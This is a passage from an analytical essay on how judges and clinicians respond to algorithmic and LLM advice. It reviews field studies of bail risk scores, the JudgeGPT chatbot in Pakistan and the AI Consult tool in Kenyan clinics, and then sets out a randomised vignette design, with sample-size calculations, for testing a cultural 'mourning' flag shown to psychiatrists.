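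Legal training alone doesn't explain the judges' behaviour. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same appeal to 91 American law students, who followed the precedent and were not clearly affected by sympathy. Posner and Saran then ran it 100 times with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and got much the same result. Even when they instructed the model to consider sympathy, its answers mentioned Horvat's later work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant. A model that gives no weight to a defendant's remorse in its own decisions can still describe that remorse in a way that moves a human reader, so this result offers little reassurance about AI summaries for judges.

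### Which influence the law permits

An experiment can show that a sympathetic portrait of a defendant influenced judges, but it can't show that the influence was improper. Spamann and Klöhn call it illegitimate because a defendant's later regret has no bearing on what the prosecution must prove. That is open to some argument, since a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant never intended the crimes, as Posner and Saran point out. At sentencing, the same regret would be an ordinary reason for leniency. Judges are obliged to consider a defendant's background at that stage, according to a post about judicial sympathy on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

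Whether a flag is relevant therefore depends on the legal question as well as on psychology. In the invented sentencing hearing, evidence about what the averted gaze means is relevant if remorse lawfully affects the sentence. A flag that affected the judge's view of whether the defendant had committed the crime would be hard to justify.

Countries also disagree about which parts of an offender's background are relevant to sentencing. A Canadian judge who ignores an Indigenous offender's circumstances makes a legal error. In the United States, Congress requires the federal sentencing guidelines to be neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, although judges may receive almost any information about a person's background and character. Software that flagged defendants because of their ancestry might help a Canadian judge comply with the law but raise serious objections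 in an American federal court.

Supporters of background reports argue that ignoring a defendant's culture doesn't make a sentence neutral. A judge who knows nothing about a defendant's upbringing will still interpret their lowered eyes, probably by the standards of the judge's own upbringing. The Supreme Court of Canada has also rejected the criticism that the Gladue rule reduces sentences because of race, reasoning that treating people the same when their circumstances differ can be unfair.

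Critics object that two people who commit the same crime may receive different sentences because of their ancestry. Victims also have a claim to the court's consideration, since many come from the same communities and have lived through the same hardships. The Department of Justice notes that judges have to weigh this, especially in cases of violence against Indigenous women. A judge may also assume that a group's history describes the life of every member.

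The objection about stereotypes is much stronger against a flag than against a good report, because a judge who sees only a flag has to guess whether the cultural explanation fits the defendant, which a report can show. The prosecution and defence can also read a Gladue report and challenge it in court, whereas a message that appears only on the judge's screen could affect a sentence without either side knowing it existed.

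## What happens when courts and clinics use these tools

Courts have used risk scores for decades, and some clinics now use LLMs that check clinicians' notes for mistakes. In these settings, real people bear the consequences if a judge or clinician follows bad advice. Nobody plants errors in the advice, so researchers often can't tell which advice was wrong. The field studies described here cover risk scores, a legal chatbot, automated readings of heart tracings and warnings about errors in medical notes, but none of them tested a cultural flag.

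### A bail score in Wisconsin

The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and covered 1,891 cases. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, to estimate risk and recommend bail conditions. Judges could release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. They saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases.

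Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, which Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2023 and 2025. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70 percent of the time, but their error rates were about the same as in cases where they didn't see it. They were too strict with people who would not have reoffended about as often, and too lenient with people who did about as often.

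The 70 percent agreement rate is weak evidence of influence, because judges would agree with the PSA in many cases without ever seeing it. Suppose the PSA recommended release on a signature for 80 percent of defendants, and judges chose it for 80 percent for unrelated reasons. Judges and the PSA would still agree in 68 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A more useful test compares the agreement rate with how often judges make the recommended decision when they can't see the recommendation.

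The unchanged error rates are better evidence, but they don't rule out a small effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would usually detect a change of 6 percentage points in an outcome that occurs in 30 percent of cases, but could easily miss a change of 3. Decisions can also change while the error rate stays the same. If the PSA led judges to correct a mistake in 5 percent of cases and make a new one in another 5 percent, the error rate would not change, but one defendant in ten would have received a different decision.

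Another result suggests that the judges didn't simply defer to the PSA. Its recommendations contained more errors than the decisions judges made alone, and in particular would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. If judges had accepted every recommendation, they would likely have made more mistakes with the PSA than without it.

### When judges overrule a score

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often overrode its recommendations and that the score's influence declined over time. Judges' departures from the score varied with the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. Of these factors, only race was linked to harsher sentences. Black offenders received longer ones, so some overrides may have reflected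 racial bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but slightly more people would have reoffended. This estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had used what they noticed in court to imprison the more dangerous people at each score, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

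Overrides can improve decisions when judges have useful information that the software lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct.

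Both groups used details beyond the score, but only one group chose details that helped. An averted gaze in court could be as poor a guide as the out-of-state address. If so, a flag that led judges to give the gaze less weight would improve their decisions, even if they never learned what it meant.

Judges can also err by giving too much weight to a relevant factor, such as the current charge. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk, and were especially likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. In simulations, the researchers' own algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. But the simulated algorithm decided alone and was more sophisticated than the scores most courts use, so these results don't show what judges would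 achieve with those scores.

### Officials who almost always agree

In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Saura and Aragó that officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time. Yet only 18 percent of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend, a figure the software doesn't display.

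The 3.2 percent disagreement rate may reflect over-reliance, but it isn't enough to show it, because it covers all assessments, including those of inmates who are obviously low risk. If RisCanvi put a tenth of inmates in the high-risk group, officials could reject almost a third of those classifications, accept all the others, and still disagree only 3.2 percent of the time.

The 18 percent figure also doesn't prove that the high-risk classifications were wrong. If only 5 percent of other inmates reoffended, an inmate with an 18 percent chance would be a much higher risk than most. But officials who have never seen the 18 percent figure could easily misread "high risk" as meaning that the inmate will probably reoffend.

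Agudo and colleagues suspect that the order of the steps contributes to the high agreement, because officials never have to state their own judgement. Officials may also agree with the software to avoid blame. An official who changes a high-risk classification could be held responsible if the inmate reoffends, whereas one who confirms it can point to the software.

### Whether judges rely on scores too much

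Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also see no sign of over-reliance, and suggest that this should reassure lawyers who worry about automation bias. They cite the frequent overrides, the Dane County result and the declining influence of Virginia's score.

The evidence for modest effects is reasonably good, though some of it suggests larger ones. In a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, Viljoen and colleagues found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with risk assessment tools. If courts would otherwise incarcerate 40 percent of defendants, a reduction of that size would lower the share to about 30 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so they rated the evidence as weak. The Dane County trial deserves more weight because it included the score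 in randomly chosen cases.

The conclusion about over-reliance is harder to defend, because an override rate doesn't show whether the advice people rejected was wrong. Two judges could each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions with a score that is wrong 300 times, and each override it 30 percent of the time. One might override only the 300 errors and get every prediction right. The other might override 300 correct scores, rely on the score every time it is wrong, and get only 400 predictions right.

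The decline in Virginia has a similar weakness, because judges there could have stopped following good recommendations while continuing to follow bad ones. The Dane County error rates are more reassuring. If judges had often accepted wrong recommendations, those rates should have risen, unless good recommendations made up for the harm. Together, the results make it unlikely that judges in these courts deferred to the tools wholesale, but they may still have followed some wrong scores they should have questioned.

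Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the high-quality studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. (*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, another American study, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), concerns Travis County, Texas.) Most of the tools also use older statistical methods. Judges might find a well-written paragraph from an LLM harder to dismiss than a number.

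### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested an LLM with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. Their chatbot, JudgeGPT, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Its footnotes cited the passages it used so that judges could check them. The judges had volunteered for a course and were randomly assigned to one of three groups.

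| | Targeted training | General training | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Access to JudgeGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject of the course | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | Technology and law | Technology and law |
| Extra logins compared with control | 56 | 10 | – |
| Extra requests compared with control | 212 | 25 | – |

Training clearly affected how much judges used the chatbot JudgeGPT, but whether the chatbot helped them resolve more cases is less certain. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges had received JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts there resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. They also estimate that the chatbot saved about $38.50 for every dollar it cost, but this figure depends on the estimate for resolved cases.

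That figure is surprisingly large given how little the judges used the chatbot. If a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole increase, and they normally handled a fifth of its cases, each of them must have resolved about 32 percent more cases than usual. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in just under 60 times and made just over 200 requests on average, or about five requests a week. They didn't report working longer hours. The chatbot may have helped with unusually slow cases, or trained judges may have passed methods on to colleagues, but the estimate may also be too high.

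The comparison of resolved cases is also weaker than the random assignment of judges might suggest. Court records gave totals only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with larger and smaller shares of early-trained judges. Those shares probably depended partly on how many judges in each district had volunteered. Districts with different shares had followed similar trends beforehand, which lessens this concern. The records also end in December 2024, before the general-training and control groups began their courses, so the researchers couldn't use them to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the training.

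The researchers found no sign that faster work led to more appeals. In districts with more trained judges, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent of the average rate, which could be due to chance. But a mistake leads to an appeal only if someone notices it and can afford to challenge it. The figures also cover only appeals within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

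To study the quality of judges' writing, Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the course. Opinions from judges with the chatbot contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, but showed no clear change in length or readability. The researchers had GPT compare each judge's earlier and later opinions. GPT rated the later opinion better 59 percent of the time for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group.

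GPT was a reasonable grader in one test, agreeing with the pooled assessment of two Pakistani lawyers 70.6 percent of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But an LLM may give higher grades to writing that another LLM has polished, and a clear, well-organised opinion can still be legally wrong.

The researchers also used an LLM to look for language biased against women or in favour of Islam, and found no clear effect of the chatbot. This is only weak evidence about bias in the decisions themselves, because a judge can treat a woman unfairly while describing her in neutral words.

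In the chat logs, nearly 60 percent of judges' requests were for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to do much of the judging, by assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. Judges made a little over 200 requests each on average, so about 40 per judge were of this last kind. Targeted training shifted use towards editing and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions, where LLMs are more likely to invent an answer.

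Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether judges adopted the chatbot's wrong answers, which is the most important question about automation bias here. Their data could help answer it. Lawyers could check a sample of the chatbot's answers against Pakistani law and then look for the same errors in the opinions that followed. They would also need to look for those errors in the control group's opinions, because judges can misread a statute without using a chatbot.

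In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of the control judges, who had no access to JudgeGPT, described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialised chatbot with a group in which many judges often used other AI tools, rather than with judges who used none.

### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed field evidence from medicine comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to review the clinical officers' notes. Researchers have studied it three times, each with a different method.

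In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked physicians to review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The physicians judged that the advice contained a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations (58 percent) appeared fully or partly in the final notes. In 547 cases, the clinician's own notes raised a safety concern before the software gave any advice. The advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22 percent).

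Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The same figures could also arise if clinicians tended to leave their notes unchanged, as they did in 62 percent of the consultations. The researchers found that most of the cases with the most serious harmful advice involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, while following helpful advice usually meant changing something.

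The second version checked notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal but had to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Penda had randomly assigned it to about half the clinicians in each clinic.

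Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the notes. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18. The physicians saw only the notes, though, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report not feeling better (3.8 percent with the tool and 4.3 percent without it). OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

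The software also checked the notes of clinicians in the comparison group but hid its warnings from them, so Korom and colleagues could see how often problems were resolved without a visible alert. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who didn't. Simply counting resolved alerts would have greatly overstated the software's influence.

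Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. The clinicians then left far fewer alerts unresolved. This is useful when the alerts are right, but the ranking rewards any change that resolves an alert, whether or not it helps the patient, so it also gives clinicians a reason to follow wrong alerts.

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision-support tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong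 prescription.

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and only 9 percent of those in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, but not a modest improvement.

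Clinicians with the tool wrote clearly better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. They also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the LLM cost about 4 cents per patient. This trial doesn't establish that better notes lead to healthier patients, though they may eventually. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) set out to review studies of this kind in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* because the tools' effects on decisions and patients remained uncertain.

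### How often professionals reject advice

Override rates vary greatly between tools. The last two rows of the table come from the study of laboratory-test alerts in which senior doctors followed more alerts than junior doctors did.

| Tool and user | Advice not followed |
|---|---|
| RisCanvi, Catalan officials | 3.2% |
| Red alerts, Kenyan clinical officers | 23.2%, with another 57.3% followed only in part |
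| PSA, Dane County judges | About 30% |
| Laboratory-test alerts, heads of service | 80.1% |
| Laboratory-test alerts, residents | 90.4% |

These rates don't show which users trust software most, because doctors should override most alerts if most are unnecessary. Penda's developers noticed during testing that clinicians began to ignore alerts when the software displayed too many. The developers also had to stop it from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't perform.

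In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. Most of those decisions must have involved neglecting good advice, because even if clinicians had followed all 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice, that would account for only 6 percent of them.

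Under-reliance therefore affected more decisions in these clinics than over-reliance did. Over-reliance could still do more total harm if the few pieces of unsafe advice were dangerous enough. Reviewers found no sign that the software had caused any of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Wrong advice sometimes leads to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10 percent of cases. Some clinicians might have misread the electrocardiogram without the software. In the laboratory experiments that Goddard combined, people working without software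 made the corresponding mistake 42 percent of the time.

### Why courts seem less affected than doctors in experiments

Doctors in the trial in Pakistan scored 14 points lower on a test of diagnostic reasoning when researchers planted errors in half of their AI recommendations, while Dane County judges made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. This difference doesn't show that judges resist automation bias better than doctors do, because the doctors' lower scores came from the planted errors, whereas the judges' result averages the effects of good and bad advice.

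Suppose a risk score is right in 70 percent of cases. It raises judges' accuracy by 9 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong. The overall change is

0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3 points

A trial like Dane County's would almost certainly miss a change that small, even though each wrong score did serious damage. So the field result doesn't rule out effects as large as those researchers find in laboratories.

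Wrong decisions are also harder to identify in court. A researcher who plants a false diagnosis knows the true one. A court can learn whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. No later event can show whether a sentence was fair, so the error rate of a flag about remorse would be even harder to measure.

The advice also differs, because a diagnosis may answer a doctor's whole question while a risk score answers only part of a judge's. At sentencing, a judge may believe the score and still depart from it because the crime deserves more or less punishment. Judges also have good reason to doubt the scores. In a review of six pretrial tools, the chance that a tool gave a higher score to a defendant who went on to offend or miss court than to one who didn't ranged from 64 to 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

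Judges often have firm views about how strict to be, and the law gives them considerable freedom to act on them. A radiologist has less reason to prefer one reading of an X-ray over another. Employers can also put more pressure on clinicians, as Penda did with its rankings. A court administration that ranked judges by how often they followed a risk score would threaten their independence.

People in laboratory experiments sometimes resist a program's advice on legal decisions too, so the difference isn't simply between courts and clinics. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68 percent of the time. They changed their answers in only 7 percent of cases. This figure may understate the program's influence, because people had no reason to change an answer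 that matched its prediction. If their initial answers differed from the program's in a third of cases, they changed about one in five of those answers.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that such results conflict partly because the experiments differ in whether participants learn how accurate the software is and whether they judge the case before seeing its advice. In Agudo's own experiments, participants who saw wrong advice about guilt were much more easily misled. To find out how much the profession matters, researchers would have to give judges and doctors equally accurate advice at the same point in the decision.

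### What professionals say about their own reliance

Every clinician with AI Consult who answered Korom's survey said it improved the care they gave, and 75 percent called the improvement substantial. Yet in the first month, they had left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. The survey answers may reflect their experience after the coaching began, so they don't necessarily contradict the records. But many clinicians were surprised when Penda showed them how they compared with their colleagues, which suggests they had misjudged how often they acted on the alerts.

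Pakistani judges' opinions of AI were also a poor guide to how much they used it. Support for using AI in judicial work rose in both groups with access to JudgeGPT, but judges with general training logged in only about ten times on average, while those with targeted training logged in more than five times as often.

Older research that didn't involve AI suggests that judges may also be wrong about what influences them. In a 1975 study of bail, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they considered many factors, including the charges, criminal record, employment and local ties, but their decisions seemed to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Prosecutors may have considered the same factors, so the judges' agreement with them doesn't prove influence here either.

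The same could happen with a flag about a defendant's averted gaze. Judges might say that they had noticed the flag and set it aside, and a court that relied on their answers could not tell whether they were mistaken. Penda had also recorded the warnings it hid from some clinicians, which is how it discovered that their colleagues were neglecting alerts.

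## How to test a prompt for unintended influence

Because there is no field study of cultural flags to rely on, a hospital that wanted to display the mourning message would have to run its own test. It could start with written cases, since no patient is harmed if the message misleads a psychiatrist. *Vignette methodologies for studying clinicians' decision-making* (Evans, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) argues that well-designed written cases can be a good guide to what clinicians do in practice, and describes their use in studying diagnosis under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. However, a psychiatrist reading a written case can't get answers to questions the researchers didn't anticipate.

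### Four versions of the message

The researchers would randomly assign each psychiatrist to one of four versions of the software. The three messages below have the same number of words and would appear in the same place on the screen.

| Version | What the psychiatrist sees |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing |
| Neutral reminder | Please check that the patient's address and telephone number are correct in the record. |
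| Mourning flag | Hearing a dead relative can be a normal part of mourning in some cultures. |
| Opposite flag | Hearing a dead relative can be a sign of psychotic depression after a bereavement. |

The neutral reminder separates the effect of the flag's content from the effect of an interruption. If psychiatrists change their diagnoses as much after a reminder about telephone numbers as after a flag about mourning, the flag's content didn't cause the change. But a reminder can have effects of its own, so one group gets no prompt. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, even a message that the AI was deferring to the clinician seems to have discouraged treatment.

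The opposite flag shows whether psychiatrists follow whichever message they see. Both flags are true, and most psychiatrists will already know both facts. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of patients whom psychiatrists at two hospitals diagnose with a psychotic disorder.

| | Neutral reminder | Mourning flag | Opposite flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, grieving patients | 40% | 30% | 50% |
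| Hospital A, psychotic patients | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Hospital B, grieving patients | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Hospital B, psychotic patients | 70% | 70% | 80% |

At Hospital A, either flag shifts psychiatrists' diagnoses by ten percentage points in the direction it suggests, whether or not it fits the patient. With the mourning flag, their sensitivity stays at 0.78, so they are no better at telling the two kinds of patient apart. At Hospital B, each flag reduces one kind of mistake without adding to the other, and the mourning flag raises sensitivity to 1.05. A test that used only grieving patients would miss this difference, because the mourning flag cuts false diagnoses from 40 to 30 percent at both hospitals.

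Each psychiatrist should see only one version, because someone who reads the flag about mourning in the first case will probably remember it in the second, even if no flag appears there.

### Cases where the flag is right and where it is wrong

Each psychiatrist would read ten cases in random order, each about a bereaved patient who hears a dead relative. Five patients are grieving normally and five have a psychotic disorder. The details that distinguish normal grief from psychosis should be in the file but take some effort to find. For example, the psychiatrist might have to read to the second page of the notes to learn whether the voice comforts the patient or tells her she deserves to die.

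If nothing in the file distinguishes the two kinds of patient, a psychiatrist who follows a wrong flag has only made a reasonable guess. If the first line makes the answer obvious, nearly everyone will get it right and the flag will have little chance to cause errors. A small pilot without messages would show whether the cases are about the right difficulty.

The researchers would also describe the same woman as a recent immigrant in half the copies, chosen at random, and as locally born in the rest. Background can be real evidence, because hearing voices may be a more common part of mourning in some communities than in others. The other details therefore need to settle the diagnosis whatever her background. If the flag then leads psychiatrists to overlook psychosis in immigrants but not in locals, background doesn't justify the difference in diagnosis.

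It helps to have many more cases than any one psychiatrist reads. If every psychiatrist reads the same ten cases and one of them is odd, recruiting more psychiatrists won't correct the result. Jabbour and colleagues drew each clinician's nine cases from a pool of 45 real patients.

Two further cases could test for omission errors. In both, the patient's culture would matter to the diagnosis, but no version of the software would show a message. If psychiatrists who had seen flags in the earlier cases asked these patients fewer questions about culture than the group with no prompts did, they may have come to rely on the software to raise the subject.

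### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The hospital should write down its pass rule before anyone sees the results. For the mourning flag, compared with the neutral reminder, the rule might be:

- Among grieving patients, false diagnoses of psychosis fall, and the whole 95 percent confidence interval is on the side of improvement.
- Among psychotic patients, missed diagnoses rise by less than 5 percentage points, and the whole interval is below 5.
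- Both results hold for every background in the test.

The second condition needs a margin because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. This condition is also stricter than requiring "no significant increase" in missed diagnoses. A trial with a dozen psychiatrists would almost never find a significant increase, so a hospital could approve a harmful flag just by running a small trial.

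The right margin depends on how common psychotic disorders are among the clinic's patients. Suppose the flag prevents a false diagnosis in 10 of every 100 patients without psychosis, and missing a psychotic disorder is ten times as bad as wrongly diagnosing one. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a psychotic disorder, the flag prevents 90 false diagnoses, and 9 extra missed cases would cancel that benefit. That is a rise of 9 percentage points in the rate of missed cases. If 250 have one, the flag prevents 75 false diagnoses, and a rise of only 3 points would cancel the benefit. A margin of 5 points could therefore be acceptable in the first clinic but not in the second.

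Researchers can make such choices public by registering them, as those who ran the trial of doctors in Pakistan did. Jabbour and colleagues also registered their study, with diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, but their article focuses on treatment decisions and puts the diagnostic results in an appendix. Their reason is sensible, since treatments are what affect patients. But a hospital that chose between two outcomes after seeing both could pick the one on which its flag passed.

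### What to measure

The final diagnosis is the most important measure, but other measures can help explain why it changed.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Count changes between a first and a final judgement | Some people change their minds without any message |
| Sensitivity and criterion | Compare diagnoses of psychotic and grieving patients | Needs a right answer for every case |
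| Confidence | Ask how sure the psychiatrist is, from 0 to 100 | People use the scale differently |
| Time | Record the seconds spent on each part of the file | A page can be open without being read |
| Further questions | Let the psychiatrist choose questions and see the answers | Clicking is easier than asking a real patient |

A test should report separate rates for switches from a wrong answer to a right one and from a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence is also more informative when reported with accuracy. A psychiatrist who accepts a wrong flag but becomes less confident may ask a colleague, while one who becomes more confident probably won't.

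For a cultural flag, the most revealing of these measures may be how many further questions psychiatrists ask. Suppose they can click on "What does the voice say?" or "Have your relatives had similar experiences?" to see the patient's answer. If they ask more questions when shown the mourning flag, it is encouraging them to investigate. If they ask fewer, they are probably treating the flag as the answer, which would be a warning sign even if their diagnoses happened to be right.

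When the prompt contains a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a judge intends to impose 24 months, sees a suggestion of 12 and settles on 18. The weight is (18 − 24) / (12 − 24) = 0.5, because the judge moved halfway to the suggestion. A judge who ignores the suggestion has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it has a weight of 1.

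The formula can give misleading results when the first judgement is close to the advice. A judge who moves from 13 months to 11 after the same 12-month suggestion has a weight of 2, although the sentence changed by only two months. If the first judgement equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Judges can also react against a suggestion. Moving from 24 months to 26 gives a weight of −0.17, and rounding negative values up to zero hides this reaction.

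A single weight also can't show whether the movement was justified. Researchers can learn more by choosing the suggestion at random and telling the judges it is random. Suppose judges who see 12 months settle on 20 on average, and those who see 30 settle on 26. An 18-month difference between the suggestions has then produced a 6-month difference between the sentences, which is an average weight of about 0.33. Information in the suggestion can't justify any of that weight, because a random number contains no information about the case.

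Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for the mourning flag because it contains no number. They could instead ask clinicians to estimate the probability of a psychotic disorder and record how many percentage points the estimate changes.

### How recording a first judgement can change the result

To count how often psychiatrists change their judgement after seeing the message, researchers have to ask for a judgement before it appears. Committing to an answer may make psychiatrists harder to influence, but being asked again may seem like a hint to change it. Either way, the test would no longer resemble a clinic where the message appears while the psychiatrist is still reading the notes.

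One solution is to ask a random half of the psychiatrists for both a first and a final judgement, and the other half only for a final one. Suppose the flag shifts diagnoses by 4 percentage points in the first group and by 10 points in the second. A hospital whose software won't ask for a first judgement should use the 10-point figure. It might also conclude that asking for one is a useful safeguard, provided the shift is smaller because psychiatrists resist wrong flags rather than all flags.

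The no-prompt version also provides a baseline for how often psychiatrists change their diagnosis on a second look. If 6 percent change it without any message and 14 percent change it after the mourning flag, the flag accounts for only about 8 percentage points of the changes.

### How many professionals the test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a shift from 30 to 40 percent in how often psychiatrists make a particular diagnosis. Researchers usually ask for 80 percent power, which means that the test would detect a real shift of this size four times in five. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm (each version of the software) is then

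(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Halving the shift to 5 percentage points would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

Ten judgements from one psychiatrist aren't independent, because some psychiatrists diagnose psychosis more readily than others. If the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

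1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This gives about 671 judgements per arm, or 68 psychiatrists with ten cases each. Four arms would need 272 psychiatrists. A calculation that ignored the correlation would give only 36 per arm, and a test of that size could easily miss the shift.

The pass rule needs more psychiatrists than this because each part of it uses only half the cases. Detecting the shift among the five grieving patients takes about 99 psychiatrists per arm. The condition on missed diagnoses takes many more. If psychiatrists miss 30 percent of psychotic disorders and the flag doesn't change that, the hospital needs about 370 per arm for an 80 percent chance of showing that any increase is below 5 points. If two backgrounds must pass separately, it needs about 600 per arm.

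Few hospitals could recruit so many. Jabbour and colleagues had only 259 clinicians in total. Widening the margin to 10 points would reduce the 600 to about 150, but the test would also pass a flag that caused psychiatrists to miss a psychotic disorder in 9 more of every 100 patients who have one. Several hospitals could share one test, or each psychiatrist could read more cases. The researchers could also assign most psychiatrists to the mourning flag and the neutral reminder, and keep the other two groups small.

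Asking for a rating instead of a yes-or-no answer can also help. The AEA RCT Registry entry for the trial in Pakistan lists a planned sample of only 25 doctors per group to detect an 8-point difference in their scores. If the researchers assumed the usual 80 percent power, they must have expected doctors' average scores to have a standard deviation of about 10 points. In the psychiatric example, the percentage of yes answers would vary about twice as much between people. But a rating can replace a yes-or-no answer only if a change in the rating would also affect what happens to patients.

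Researchers may also want to show that the flag has a larger effect on one kind of case than on another, which is called an interaction. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about four times the total sample needed to detect an overall effect of 10 points. Splitting the sample in two doubles the variance of each estimated effect, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles it again. A two-arm study would therefore need about 540 psychiatrists instead of 136.

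That multiplier applies when each psychiatrist judges only one kind of case. If each judges five grieving and five psychotic patients, their general readiness to diagnose psychosis largely cancels out when the researchers compare the two kinds of case. Under the same assumptions, the total falls from about 540 to about 256.

### When nobody knows the right answer

For many medical questions, researchers can get a fairly reliable answer from the records. Jabbour and colleagues, for example, had several physicians review each patient's chart. For the mourning flag, the best cases would come from real patients whom clinicians had followed for at least six months, since ordinary grief and psychotic depression usually become easier to tell apart with time. A panel could review the whole record, including what happened later, without seeing any flag. Some panel members should know the patient's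 community.

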